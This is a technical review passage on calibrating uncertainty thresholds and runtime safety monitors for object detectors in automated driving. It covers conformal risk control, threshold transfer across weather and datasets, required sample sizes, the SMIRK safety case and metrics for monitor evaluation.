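*Conformal risk control* is a simpler rule for errors that can only decrease as the setting becomes more cautious. Missed objects are the natural example, because lowering the score threshold only adds boxes. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be the share of annotated objects in image $i$ that have no matching detection scoring at least $\tau$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting, here the highest $\tau$, for which

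$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average of $L_i(\tau)$ over the $n$ calibration images. The second term allows for the worst case in the next image, in which the detector misses everything. With 128 images and a limit of 20%, the average share of missed objects must be at most 19.4%.

This guarantee is weaker than that of Learn then Test. It holds on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so the set she has can yield a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit. Learn then Test keeps the probability of choosing such a threshold below $\delta$.

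Conformal risk control in this form is also unsuited to limiting the share of detections that are wrong, because that share can rise or fall as the filter becomes looser. If the most certain box in a frame is wrong, accepting only that box gives a share of 100%, and accepting nine correct ones as well reduces it to 10%. For errors that behave this way, Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a case in which the expected error comes arbitrarily close to its maximum even when the procedure is used. Newer versions can handle such errors under additional conditions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) requires the selection procedure to be stable, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires enough calibration data relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

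### Why the guarantee covers only similar data

Neither method makes assumptions about how the detector works. But Learn then Test assumes that all frames are independent draws from one distribution, and conformal risk control assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Both therefore require the next frame to be like a random frame from the selection data, so a threshold selected in clear weather loses its guarantee when it starts to rain.

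A threshold chosen on recordings that include rain can still exceed the error limit when it rains more often. Suppose a threshold leaves 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain. If 10% of the recorded frames show rain, the average is 9.8%, which meets a limit of 10%. In a month when it rains half the time, the average is 13%. The guarantee applies to the weather mix of the recordings, which the detector may never encounter again. The threshold meets the limit for every mix only if it does so in each kind of weather separately.

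If engineers know how much more or less common each kind of image is in operation than in the recordings, they can weight the calibration images accordingly. This restores the guarantee as long as images that look the same have the same kinds of annotations in both settings. Weighting does not help with conditions absent from the recordings, because there are no images to weight.

Without any correction, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound on how far the guarantee can deteriorate:

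$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}]\le\alpha+B\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{TV}(Z_i,Z_{n+1})$$

$B$ is the largest possible loss, and TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of a calibration image $Z_i$ and the new image $Z_{n+1}$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Even small distances can make the bound useless. With 1,000 calibration images and a distance of 0.001 for each, the sum is 1, which is the largest possible miss rate. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives less weight to calibration data that differ from the current situation, but a car in heavy rain cannot measure the distance that remains.

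A more practical option is to calibrate for each condition. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) provides a guarantee for each group of inputs, and the groups may overlap. This approach requires annotated data from every group.

### Testing a threshold in a new condition

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung selected an uncertainty threshold in one condition and applied it unchanged in another. They detected cars in LiDAR data using ensembles of four PointPillars networks, one ensemble for KITTI and another for nuScenes. An ensemble forms a detection only if at least three of its networks predict a box in the same place. The detection counts as correct if it matches an annotated car with an IoU of at least 0.5.

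Each detection has two uncertainty indicators. The spatial indicator measures how much the networks' boxes differ:

$$u_s=1-\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathrm{IoU}(b_k,b_l)$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_m$ are the boxes of the $m$ networks that contribute to the detection. If three boxes have IoUs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with each other, $u_s$ is 0.3. The existence indicator is one minus the average confidence of all four networks:

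$$u_e=1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k$$

If a network outputs no box, its confidence $s_k$ is 0. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0 average 0.625, so $u_e = 1 - 0.625 = 0.375$. Neither indicator is an entropy, but for detections with an average confidence above 0.5, ranking by the binary entropy of that average would give the same order as ranking by $u_e$.

The filter accepts a detection if its indicator is at or below the threshold. For each frame, Patel and Jung calculate the share of accepted detections that are wrong, counting a frame without accepted detections as zero. The average of these shares over frames is the false acceptance proportion, which must stay below the limit $\alpha$.

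They select a threshold with Learn then Test in one condition, using $\delta=0.05$. On separate data from the other condition, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion. The test has three possible outcomes:

- The limit is *applicable* if the whole interval lies at or below it, so the data show that the threshold still meets the limit.
- It is *not applicable* if the whole interval lies above it.
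- It is *not determined* if the interval includes values on both sides.

Sometimes even the strictest candidate fails in the first condition, and there is no threshold to transfer.

Patel and Jung transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far detections, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. They separated near from far at the median detection distance, about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes. The rain data came from 24 daytime scenes whose descriptions mention rain. The comparison between datasets served as a control because changing the dataset also changed the detector, the sensor and the location.

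Before calculating any outcomes, they set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and exploratory limits of 5% and 10% to see where the test could reach a decision. They evaluated the data once with frames as the independent units and once with whole recorded sequences. The results differ greatly, and only the evaluation by sequence accounts for the dependence between frames.

### AUROC can stay the same while the limit fails

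Counted in frames, 168 of the 240 transfers gave a clear outcome, either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five random divisions of the data. Two distance transfers failed in some divisions, and no weather transfer failed. At the 10% limit, transfers from near to far and from clear weather to rain failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. In the opposite directions, the thresholds always met the limit.

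Four of the failing transfers show different changes in the detections:

| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

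AUROC fell as distance increased, so an engineer monitoring it would notice a problem. In rain, the false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 to 0.17 with the threshold selected at the 10% limit, even though AUROC did not fall.

The main reason is that wrong detections were more common in rain. Suppose a filter rejects 80% of the wrong detections and 5% of the correct ones in both kinds of weather:

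| | 33% wrong before filtering | 42% wrong before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections accepted, per 1,000 detections | 66 | 84 |
| Correct detections accepted, per 1,000 detections | 636.5 | 551 |
| Share of wrong detections among those accepted | 9% | 13% |

The filter works equally well in both cases, but it meets a 10% limit only in the first. If $w$ is the share of wrong detections before filtering, $m$ the share of wrong ones rejected and $i$ the share of correct ones kept, the share of wrong detections among those accepted is

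$$\frac{w(1-m)}{w(1-m)+(1-w)\,i}$$

AUROC depends only on how the indicator ranks wrong detections against correct ones, so it does not change with $w$. The effect can be much larger than in this example. At far distance on KITTI, where 76% of detections are wrong, 40% of the detections the same filter keeps would be wrong, even before accounting for the weaker separation that Patel and Jung measured there.

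The average share of wrong detections per frame also depends on which frames they fall in. Suppose one frame has ten accepted detections and another has two, and two of the twelve are wrong. If both wrong detections are in the first frame, the average is 10% (20% and 0%). If both are in the second, it is 50% (0% and 100%). In rain, the share of wrong detections among all accepted ones rose from 12% to 17%, a smaller rise than in the average over frames. Wrong detections must therefore have become more concentrated in frames with few accepted detections.

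The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed mainly because the spatial indicator's values were lower on KITTI, even though it separated correct from wrong detections better there. The median for correct detections was 0.12 on KITTI and 0.23 on nuScenes, so a threshold suited to nuScenes was too loose. At the 10% limit, it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. AUROC does not measure this shift either. Entropy can have the same problem, because its scale can also differ between detectors.

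These comparisons do not prove that rain caused the failures, because the rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. Some detections counted as wrong may have been real cars that were not annotated, and Patel and Jung did not measure how many.

### Meeting the limit by rejecting most cars

Many thresholds met the 1% limit after a transfer, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. This is mainly because a 1% limit is very strict for these detectors, not because the conditions changed. Even thresholds selected directly in the new condition kept a median of at most 33%.

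A filter can meet the limit even if every detection it accepts is wrong. Frames without accepted detections count as zero, so a threshold that accepts nothing in more than 99% of frames meets a 1% limit. The spatial threshold from KITTI came close to this on nuScenes, where it kept almost none of the correct detections. For every successful transfer, Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections kept.

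This share doesn't count the cars that the ensemble missed before filtering. On nuScenes, the ensemble's detections matched only 39.8% of the annotated cars, so a filter that kept 29% of the correct detections would pass on about 12% of them. The networks had completed only about half of the usual training on this dataset, so a detector in a product should do better.

### How many recordings are enough?

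An engineer can calculate the minimum amount of data before recording anything. The most favourable result is that no unit, whether a frame or a whole recording, contains an accepted wrong detection. If each unit is either entirely free of such errors or counts as a complete failure, and the true failure rate is just above $\alpha$, the probability of $n$ independent units without a failure is close to $(1-\alpha)^n$. For the data to rule out such a rate at error probability $\delta'$, this must be at most $\delta'$:

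$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta'}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a limit of 1% and $\delta=0.05$, selecting a threshold requires at least $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99$, or 299 units. Testing it requires 368, because the two-sided confidence interval assigns half the error probability to each end, giving $\delta'=0.025$. For a limit of 0.1%, selection alone requires 2,995. These minimums assume that no unit fails. With one failure, an exact binomial test at the 1% limit would need 473 units instead of 299.

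The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 annotated frames, but they come from only 150 scenes. If the detector mistakes a roadside container for a car, it may repeat the mistake in the next twenty frames as the recording vehicle drives past. Counting those frames as twenty independent trials greatly overstates the evidence, because they all show the same container.

After Patel and Jung set aside scenes for selecting thresholds, 67 scenes remain for testing. When whole scenes are the units, the lowest limit these data could confirm is about 5.4%, even if no scene contained an accepted wrong detection. Treating the roughly 2,700 frames in these scenes as independent would suggest a limit of 0.14% from the same recordings. Each test set had only 9 to 12 rain scenes, so the lowest limit the data could confirm in rain was between about 26% and 34%.

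When sequences are counted instead of frames, only 5 of the 240 transfers gave a clear outcome. All five were on nuScenes, and in each the threshold met the exploratory limit of 10%. No transfer clearly failed, but most had too little data to show either success or failure. The frame-level failures in rain and at far distance are therefore plausible warnings, but they have no valid error probability. They recurred when Patel and Jung kept each sequence entirely in either the selection or the test data but still counted frames, so having neighbouring frames in both sets is not their only cause.

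*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) also uses whole recordings as units, calibrating a monitor with one score per recording. This guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the monitor detects every relevant time step in a new recording.

The 667 units needed to select and test a threshold at the 1% limit would take less than four hours of 20-second scenes for each condition, but making them independent is harder. Scenes cut from one drive share the same car, day and weather, so even the scenes in nuScenes are not fully independent. Collecting 368 independent test recordings in rain requires many separate drives, which take far more planning than recording for one wet afternoon.

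### Guarantees for missed objects

The limit in Patel and Jung's study covers only wrong detections that the filter accepts, not missed objects, which increase as the filter becomes stricter. Patel and Jung recommend a separate limit on missed objects, which would need its own test in each condition and its own minimum number of recordings.

Several researchers have developed such limits for camera-based detectors. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues controlled three properties of a detector on COCO at once. Their targets were a recall of only 50%, an average IoU of 50% between predicted and true outlines, and a predicted set that contained the correct class for 75% of objects.

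The guarantee's usefulness depends on how a miss is defined. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) first calibrates the score threshold, then enlarges the remaining boxes and adds possible classes to them. In the main experiments, the first step only compares the number of boxes with the number of annotated objects, so four boxes on signposts would satisfy it in an image with four undetected pedestrians. The second step matches each annotated object with the nearest reported box and enlarges all boxes until they cover enough of the objects on average. A missed pedestrian therefore increases the box size needed, and the planning software may then treat much of the road as blocked.

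*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which at least one retained box of the correct class must cover a fixed share of the object, such as 50%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) limits how often an alarm for the whole image misses a fire and does not require a separate box for each object.

#### The cost of limiting misses at night

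Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested a limit on missed objects across weather conditions. They used the camera detector YOLOv8x without retraining it, and calibrated its score threshold by conformal risk control to keep the average share of annotated objects missed per image at or below 20%.

On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for the night conditions brought misses back within the 20% limit, but they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On DAWN, a collection of traffic images in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

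The guarantee thus holds when the calibration images come from the right condition, but it is impractical at night, because an alarm that goes off 43 times in every image gives the planning software almost no usable information. The car also has to recognise the condition to choose the right threshold, and the weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog from camera images.

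A 20% limit on misses is also very lenient for pedestrians, and some stricter limits are impossible to meet at any threshold. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, the lowest the detector reported. The guarantee also averages over objects and images, so it can hold even if the detector misses nearly all pedestrians in dark clothes, provided it finds enough cars.

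Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting the engineer specify how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If this number is $\lambda$ and a box has probability $p$ of being a real object, it is worth keeping if

$$1-p\le\lambda p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For $\lambda=10$, the rule keeps every box with at least a 9.1% probability of being correct. A meta-classifier trained on BDD100K estimates this probability from the detector's outputs. One version used only each box's score, position and surroundings. Another added 48 measurements, including the entropy of the class probabilities. Adding them reduced the weighted total of misses and false alarms by 2.8% on BDD100K and 0.5% on DAWN, so entropy can have contributed only a little.

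This rule works without a weather label, but it needs accurate probabilities, and their accuracy also depends on conditions. In the DAWN fog images, 17% of the boxes with predicted probabilities near the 9.1% cut-off were real objects. The meta-classifier underestimated this probability by almost half, so the rule would discard some boxes that should be kept under the engineer's choice of $\lambda$.

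## What can an uncertainty signal contribute to a safety analysis?

An entropy threshold that works in all weather still reduces risk only if a person or system acts on it. An engineer can inspect the flagged images, or the car can slow down. The signal must meet very different requirements for each action, so evidence that justifies one may not justify the other.

### The case for using uncertainty

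Detectors can make errors with high confidence, so engineers have a good reason to care about uncertainty. Willers and colleagues (2020) and Abrecht and colleagues (2023) list overconfident outputs among the safety concerns about neural networks in automated driving.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports two reservations from Willers and colleagues. They say that it is still unclear how to decide whether a safety argument covers a concern sufficiently, and that accuracy metrics alone cannot establish safety.

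Peng and colleagues proposed "SOTIF entropy", which turns a detector's entropy into a measure of risk during driving. But risk depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, and class entropy does not include an object's position or speed. Two pedestrian detections with a score of 0.6 both have a binary entropy of 0.97 bits, even if one person is in the lane ten metres ahead and the other is behind a fence. A useful risk measure therefore has to combine entropy with distance and motion. Even then, if it uses only reported boxes, it cannot account for pedestrians the detector missed.

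### Uncertainty as a fault detector

Researchers often say that uncertainty estimates are important for safety without explaining how the estimates would make a car safer. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), Aravantinos and Schlicht collected several such statements, including one by Le and colleagues, and found a "gut feeling" that uncertainty helps but little connection to the methods that safety engineers use.

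Safety engineers first identify the hazards of the whole vehicle, then derive safety goals from them, and only later set requirements for a component such as the detector. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore reject the idea of making a neural network safe on its own. Whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision also depends on the other sensors, the planning software and the brakes.

The closest counterpart to an uncertainty alarm may be a runtime safety mechanism, which ISO 26262 describes mainly for hardware. If engineers cannot make a fault rare enough, they can try to detect it in operation and prevent its consequences. To do this, they need a list of possible faults, a way to detect each one and a reaction to each detection.

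The list of errors has to be more specific than "false negative". Aravantinos and Schlicht give examples such as a missed pedestrian, a missed bicycle, a pedestrian mistaken for a car, and an orientation that is wrong by less than 5 or 10 degrees. Each may call for a different level of rigour. Class entropy might rise when a pedestrian looks somewhat like a cyclist, but it is not directly related to a wrong orientation.

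Hardware mechanisms deal mostly with random failures, while software failures are normally systematic, meaning that the same input always produces the same failure. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks still resemble hardware in that their failures are unpredictable. For example, a detector may suddenly miss a pedestrian who moves slightly to one side. However, engineers cannot treat these failures as independent, because a detector that overlooks a certain kind of clothing may do so in every frame and in every car with the same software.

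A fault is either present or absent, so engineers need a threshold more than a finely graded uncertainty value. Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest testing how many faults the thresholded signal detects instead of trying to establish what the value means. The share of faults detected is the *diagnostic coverage*, a term from ISO 26262.

Coverage is a much clearer target than "good uncertainty", but it is not sufficient, because an alarm that never stops has 100% coverage. The confidence alarm that Yatbaz and colleagues tested on LiDAR data came close to this, going off in almost every frame. Engineers therefore also need to measure false alarms and find out how each one affects the car.

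### Finding triggering conditions

During development, engineers can use entropy to search recordings for conditions that might cause errors. Borg and colleagues place this search at two points in the SOTIF process. Engineers identify triggering conditions when they analyse the causes of a risk, and they look again for unknown hazardous scenarios during validation. Once they know about a scenario, they can test it and try to make it safer.

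Suppose 3% of all frames have high entropy, but 12% of frames with a low sun do. This makes low sun a candidate triggering condition. To test this, engineers need to annotate frames with and without a low sun and compare the miss rates, preferably on similar roads with similar traffic. If the detector misses 6% of pedestrians in low sun and 2% otherwise, low sun is worth studying further. If it misses 2% in both cases, the glare probably raises entropy without causing more misses.

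Many false alarms are acceptable in this use, because each one takes up some working time but endangers nobody. The greater danger is that engineers take an empty list of conditions as reassurance. Entropy can add conditions to the list, but engineers also need accident reports, expert analysis and annotated tests to look for conditions in which the detector is confidently wrong.

### Choosing images to annotate

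Entropy can also help engineers decide which images to annotate. For this, it only has to select more useful images than random selection would, which is a much lower standard than an alarm in a car has to meet.

Too few of the activation monitor's alarms in the same LiDAR test were correct for it to trigger emergency braking, but it could still help engineers choose which frames to annotate. If they annotated 1,000 frames that it flagged with its threshold set for 50% recall, they would find about 270 in which the detector missed an object, compared with 150 in 1,000 randomly chosen frames. Engineers who chose frames by low maximum confidence would probably have found fewer misses than with random selection, because that signal ranked frames worse than chance.

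A fair test of selecting training images by entropy would train two copies of the detector on equal numbers of new images, one set selected by entropy and the other at random, and compare how many pedestrians each copy misses. The copy trained on the entropy-selected images has to miss fewer pedestrians, by more than the variation between training runs. The selection also has to leave out enough images to be worthwhile, and the method that Heidecker and colleagues tested did not leave out enough.

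Engineers should still annotate a random sample of low-entropy frames. If they check 1,000 of 500,000 such frames and find that the detector missed a pedestrian in 30, this suggests that it missed pedestrians in about 15,000 of the 500,000. Selecting only high-entropy frames for annotation would have left all of these out, and the engineers could have wrongly concluded that the detector made no errors on low-entropy frames.

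### Triggering a fallback in the car

A fallback is a reaction such as slowing down, braking or handing control to the driver, so false alarms affect traffic directly. A camera at ten frames per second produces 36,000 frames per hour, so false alarms in only 0.1% of them would trigger up to 36 fallbacks per hour. An engineer could easily review 36 images, but a car that brakes that often for no reason would be unacceptable.

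The alarm also has to come early enough. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 45 metres to stop, which is the distance it travels in 3.2 seconds at that speed. An alarm one second before a collision leaves only 14 metres. Such an alarm may reduce the speed of impact, but an evaluation based on the number of flagged frames would score it the same as an alarm that prevents the collision.

To justify a fallback, engineers therefore need to know the coverage for each relevant fault, the rate of false alarms, how much time is left to react and how dangerous the reaction itself is. They need this evidence for every condition in which the car will rely on the alarm, because a threshold that works in one condition may not work in another.

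### How a monitor entered the safety case for SMIRK

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the work into six stages and produces 34 pieces of documentation.

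They restricted SMIRK to very easy conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Their hazard analysis identified two main dangers, both of which can be fatal. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for one who isn't there. The driver can still brake in the first case, but can do almost nothing to prevent the braking in the second.

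When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, SMIRK uses a YOLOv5 detector to check the camera image for a pedestrian. If the detector finds one, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

SMIRK runs the monitor only when YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian, so the monitor can prevent braking but never start it. This suits its purpose of preventing ghost braking, but the monitor cannot help when YOLOv5 misses a pedestrian.

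For this check, Borg and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Images unlike the training data usually have a larger reconstruction error, and the monitor rejects an image if the error exceeds a threshold. They did not use entropy, although they call the software module around the check the "Uncertainty Manager". Because this YOLOv5 detector has only one class, an entropy check in the same place would have had nearly the same effect as raising the score threshold from 0.448.

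The monitor was essential to the safety case. One requirement limited wrong detections to 0.1% per image for pedestrians up to 80 metres away, and the detector alone did not meet it. An independent team obtained the following results on images that the developers had not used:

| | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Wrong detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
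| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians per image within 50 m (limit 7%) | 0.18% | 3.2% |

With the monitor, SMIRK met both limits, but it lost nine correct detections for every wrong one it removed. The actual benefit was even smaller, because about half of the 330 wrong detections were badly fitting boxes on children, for whom braking would have been right. All 2,762 additional misses were of pedestrians within 50 metres. This increase was large but still within the generous 7% limit.

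The additional misses were also concentrated on one pedestrian. A construction worker, the only adult man in these test images, accounted for 92% of the increase. Misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, those of the only woman from 74 to 87, and those of the child from 4,126 to 4,329, most of them beyond 80 metres. A likely reason is that the construction worker looked less like the three people in the training images than the woman and child did. An average over all pedestrians does not show that the monitor failed mainly for one of them.

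Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK continues to treat it as an anomaly, so one rejection can affect more than a single frame. In tests of the complete system, SMIRK still braked for the pedestrian in all 25 planned scenarios, and the car avoided a collision in 23. It also passed 25 versions with slightly altered distances and speeds, and it never braked for the geometric shapes that served as false targets. But even if these 50 pedestrian tests were independent samples from real use, they would be compatible with a failure to brake in almost 6% of cases.

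In their safety case, Borg and colleagues linked the monitor to a named hazard, gave it a requirement with a numerical limit, specified its place in the decision process and tested its effect on both kinds of error. An argument that relies on an entropy monitor would need the same four elements.

### From correct alarms to prevented accidents

AUROC measures how well a signal ranks cases, but not how many correct and wrong predictions the monitor accepts at a chosen threshold. Henne and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures for this. *Remaining error* is the share of all cases in which the monitor accepts a wrong prediction, and *remaining accuracy* is the share in which it accepts a correct one.

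Suppose a detector is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a monitor rejects 60 of the wrong predictions and 90 of the correct ones. The monitor accepts the other 40 wrong predictions and 810 correct ones, so the remaining error is 4% and the remaining accuracy is 81%. Rejecting every prediction would reduce both measures to 0%, so using them together reveals a monitor that always raises an alarm.

These measures count every error equally and end with the monitor's decision. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, include what happens to the vehicle afterwards. They give each situation a safety score and a mission score, which measures progress towards the destination, and add up these scores over the time that follows a prediction. Let $S_f$ be the average safety total with the detector alone, $S_{f,m}$ the total with the monitor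 and $S_{f^*}$ the total with a perfect detector. $M_f$ and $M_{f,m}$ are the corresponding mission totals. The three measures are

$$\text{Safety Gain}=S_{f,m}-S_f$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard}=S_{f^*}-S_{f,m}$$

$$\text{Availability Cost}=M_f-M_{f,m}$$

Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains. Their sum is the hazard of the detector without a monitor. Availability Cost is the progress the vehicle loses because of the monitor.

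#### The pedestrian avoidance experiment

Guerin and colleagues applied these measures to a simulated car with a YOLOv5 detector. In each run, a pedestrian stepped onto the road from between parked cars. The car braked if the detector reported a pedestrian in a critical area ahead. It also braked if a monitor, which did not use entropy, found unusually low image contrast or implausible changes in the boxes, such as a box suddenly appearing in front of the car.

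They ran the scenario 53 times for up to 220 frames each, with disturbances such as smoke, rain, sun flare and missing parts of the image. They then scored the same monitor in two ways. One counted frames in which it recognised a detector error, and the other counted accidents and lost driving time:

| Scoring | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting model errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
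| Preventing accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks very good when judged by model errors, but it prevented only half the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The detector made an error in 24.7% of the frames, and the monitor caught about three quarters of these errors while rejecting few correct frames.

The loss is large because a single alarm ends the run. If false alarms occurred independently in 1% of frames, only 11% of the runs would get through 220 frames without one, and the car would lose about 60% of its driving time on average. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which reduces the loss, but a low rate per frame can still be unacceptable over a whole journey.

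The exact values depend heavily on the simulation. The simulated car stopped instantly, which made late alarms more useful than they would be on a road, and it never drove on after an alarm, which made false alarms more disruptive. There were also only about eight accidents (15% of 53 runs), of which the monitor prevented four, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The experiment is convincing evidence that the two ways of scoring can disagree, but weak evidence about how many accidents such a monitor would prevent.

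False alarms can also reduce safety directly. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones making emergency landings. If the monitor rejected every landing site, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was, possibly above a road. The Safety Gain was 0.805 when they counted recognised unsafe sites, but only 0.108 when they scored where the drone finally landed. Similarly, if a car brakes because of a false alarm, a driver behind may not be able to stop in time.

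### Three monitors for runway detection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used the same measures for a detector that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. It combined three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned range for a landing. The second compared the brightness, saturation, edges and entropy of the image with those of the training images. The entropy here is again that of the image, not of the detector's predictions. The third compared values from the detector's final layer for each detected box with those of correct detections.

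The detector made an error in 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The table gives all results as shares of all images, with an added column for the errors that would be caught by rejecting equally many images at random:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors caught at random | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
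| Values inside the detector | 4.0% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The detector was still wrong in 17.7% of the accepted images, only slightly less than without the monitors. In the terms of Henne and colleagues, the remaining error was 10.5% and the remaining accuracy 48.7%. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too large for safety-critical systems.

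The monitor inside the detector did best on these images, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection. It failed on images with added noise. At the strongest noise level, the detector was wrong in 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected 13.2% of all images. Those rejections caught errors in only 4.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in 10.8%. The detector plausibly found no runway in many of the noisy images, which left the monitor without a box to check. This would be the same problem that entropy has with missed pedestrians.

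The image statistics worked much better under strong disturbances, because they do not depend on the detector. But the monitor based on them also rejected many images the detector could handle. In medium fog, the detector made errors in 26.1% of images. The monitor caught most of these (19.9% of all images), but it also rejected another 58.7% in which the detector was right. An aircraft may be able to abandon its approach in such weather, but a car already in the fog needs a fallback it can sustain, such as driving more slowly.

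### Giving more weight to dangerous errors

To make dangerous errors count for more, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, assign each object a weight based on its distance $d$ from the car, the closest distance $r$ at which it would pass if both kept their current velocity, and the time $t$ until then. Each quantity has a limit beyond which it no longer counts:

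$$\kappa_d=\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\right)$$

The values $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ follow the same formula with the limits $R_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$. The combined weight is

$$\kappa=1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

It lies between 0 and 1 and is high if at least one of the three values is high.

Suppose the limits are 20 metres for both distances and 8 seconds for the time. A pedestrian 10 metres away who would pass within 1 metre of the car in 1 second has a weight of almost exactly 1. A pedestrian 18 metres away whose distance from the car is increasing has $\kappa_r=\kappa_t=0$ and a weight of 0.19.

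Ceccarelli and Montecchi use these weights to calculate a *safety-weighted recall*, which is essentially the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all objects. If a scene contains the pedestrian in danger and nine people with a weight of 0.19 each, a detector that misses one person has an ordinary recall of 90%, whichever person it misses. Its weighted recall is 63% if it misses the pedestrian in danger and 93% if it misses one of the others.

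The study compared nine detectors on cars in nuScenes with 1,500 combinations of limits. The weighted ranking of the detectors differed from the usual one for 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the true position, and for 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 metres. The detector with the best ordinary average precision often lost first place, but sometimes by a tiny margin, such as 0.7895 against 0.7903, so a changed ranking does not always mean an important difference in safety. The test did not include pedestrians.

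Choosing the limits is also a safety decision. With $R_{\max}=20$ metres, a pedestrian on the pavement whom the car will pass at a distance of 4 metres has $\kappa_r=0.96$, so the weights hardly distinguish her from someone in the lane. With $R_{\max}=5$ metres, $\kappa_r$ falls to 0.36. But the formula assumes constant velocity, and a child on the pavement may suddenly run onto the road. Lower limits focus the evaluation on immediate danger and make it less sensitive to people who could soon be in danger.

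#### Good averages and dangerous misses

Engineers can likewise weight the errors a monitor catches. Otherwise, common and harmless errors can determine the result. If every group of errors is compared with the same correct cases, the overall AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by the number of errors in each group. Suppose 95% of missed pedestrians are small and distant, and an indicator has an AUROC of 0.85 for them. The other 5% are close to the car, and for them its AUROC is only 0.30, far worse than chance. The overall AUROC is still 0.82.

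Entropy may plausibly flag missed pedestrians more reliably when they are distant than when they are near. A distant person may receive a middling score, which gives high entropy. But the detector may confidently treat a large, clearly visible person as background if she looks unlike anyone in the training data, and entropy would then be low. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens, so engineers would have to test near pedestrians separately.

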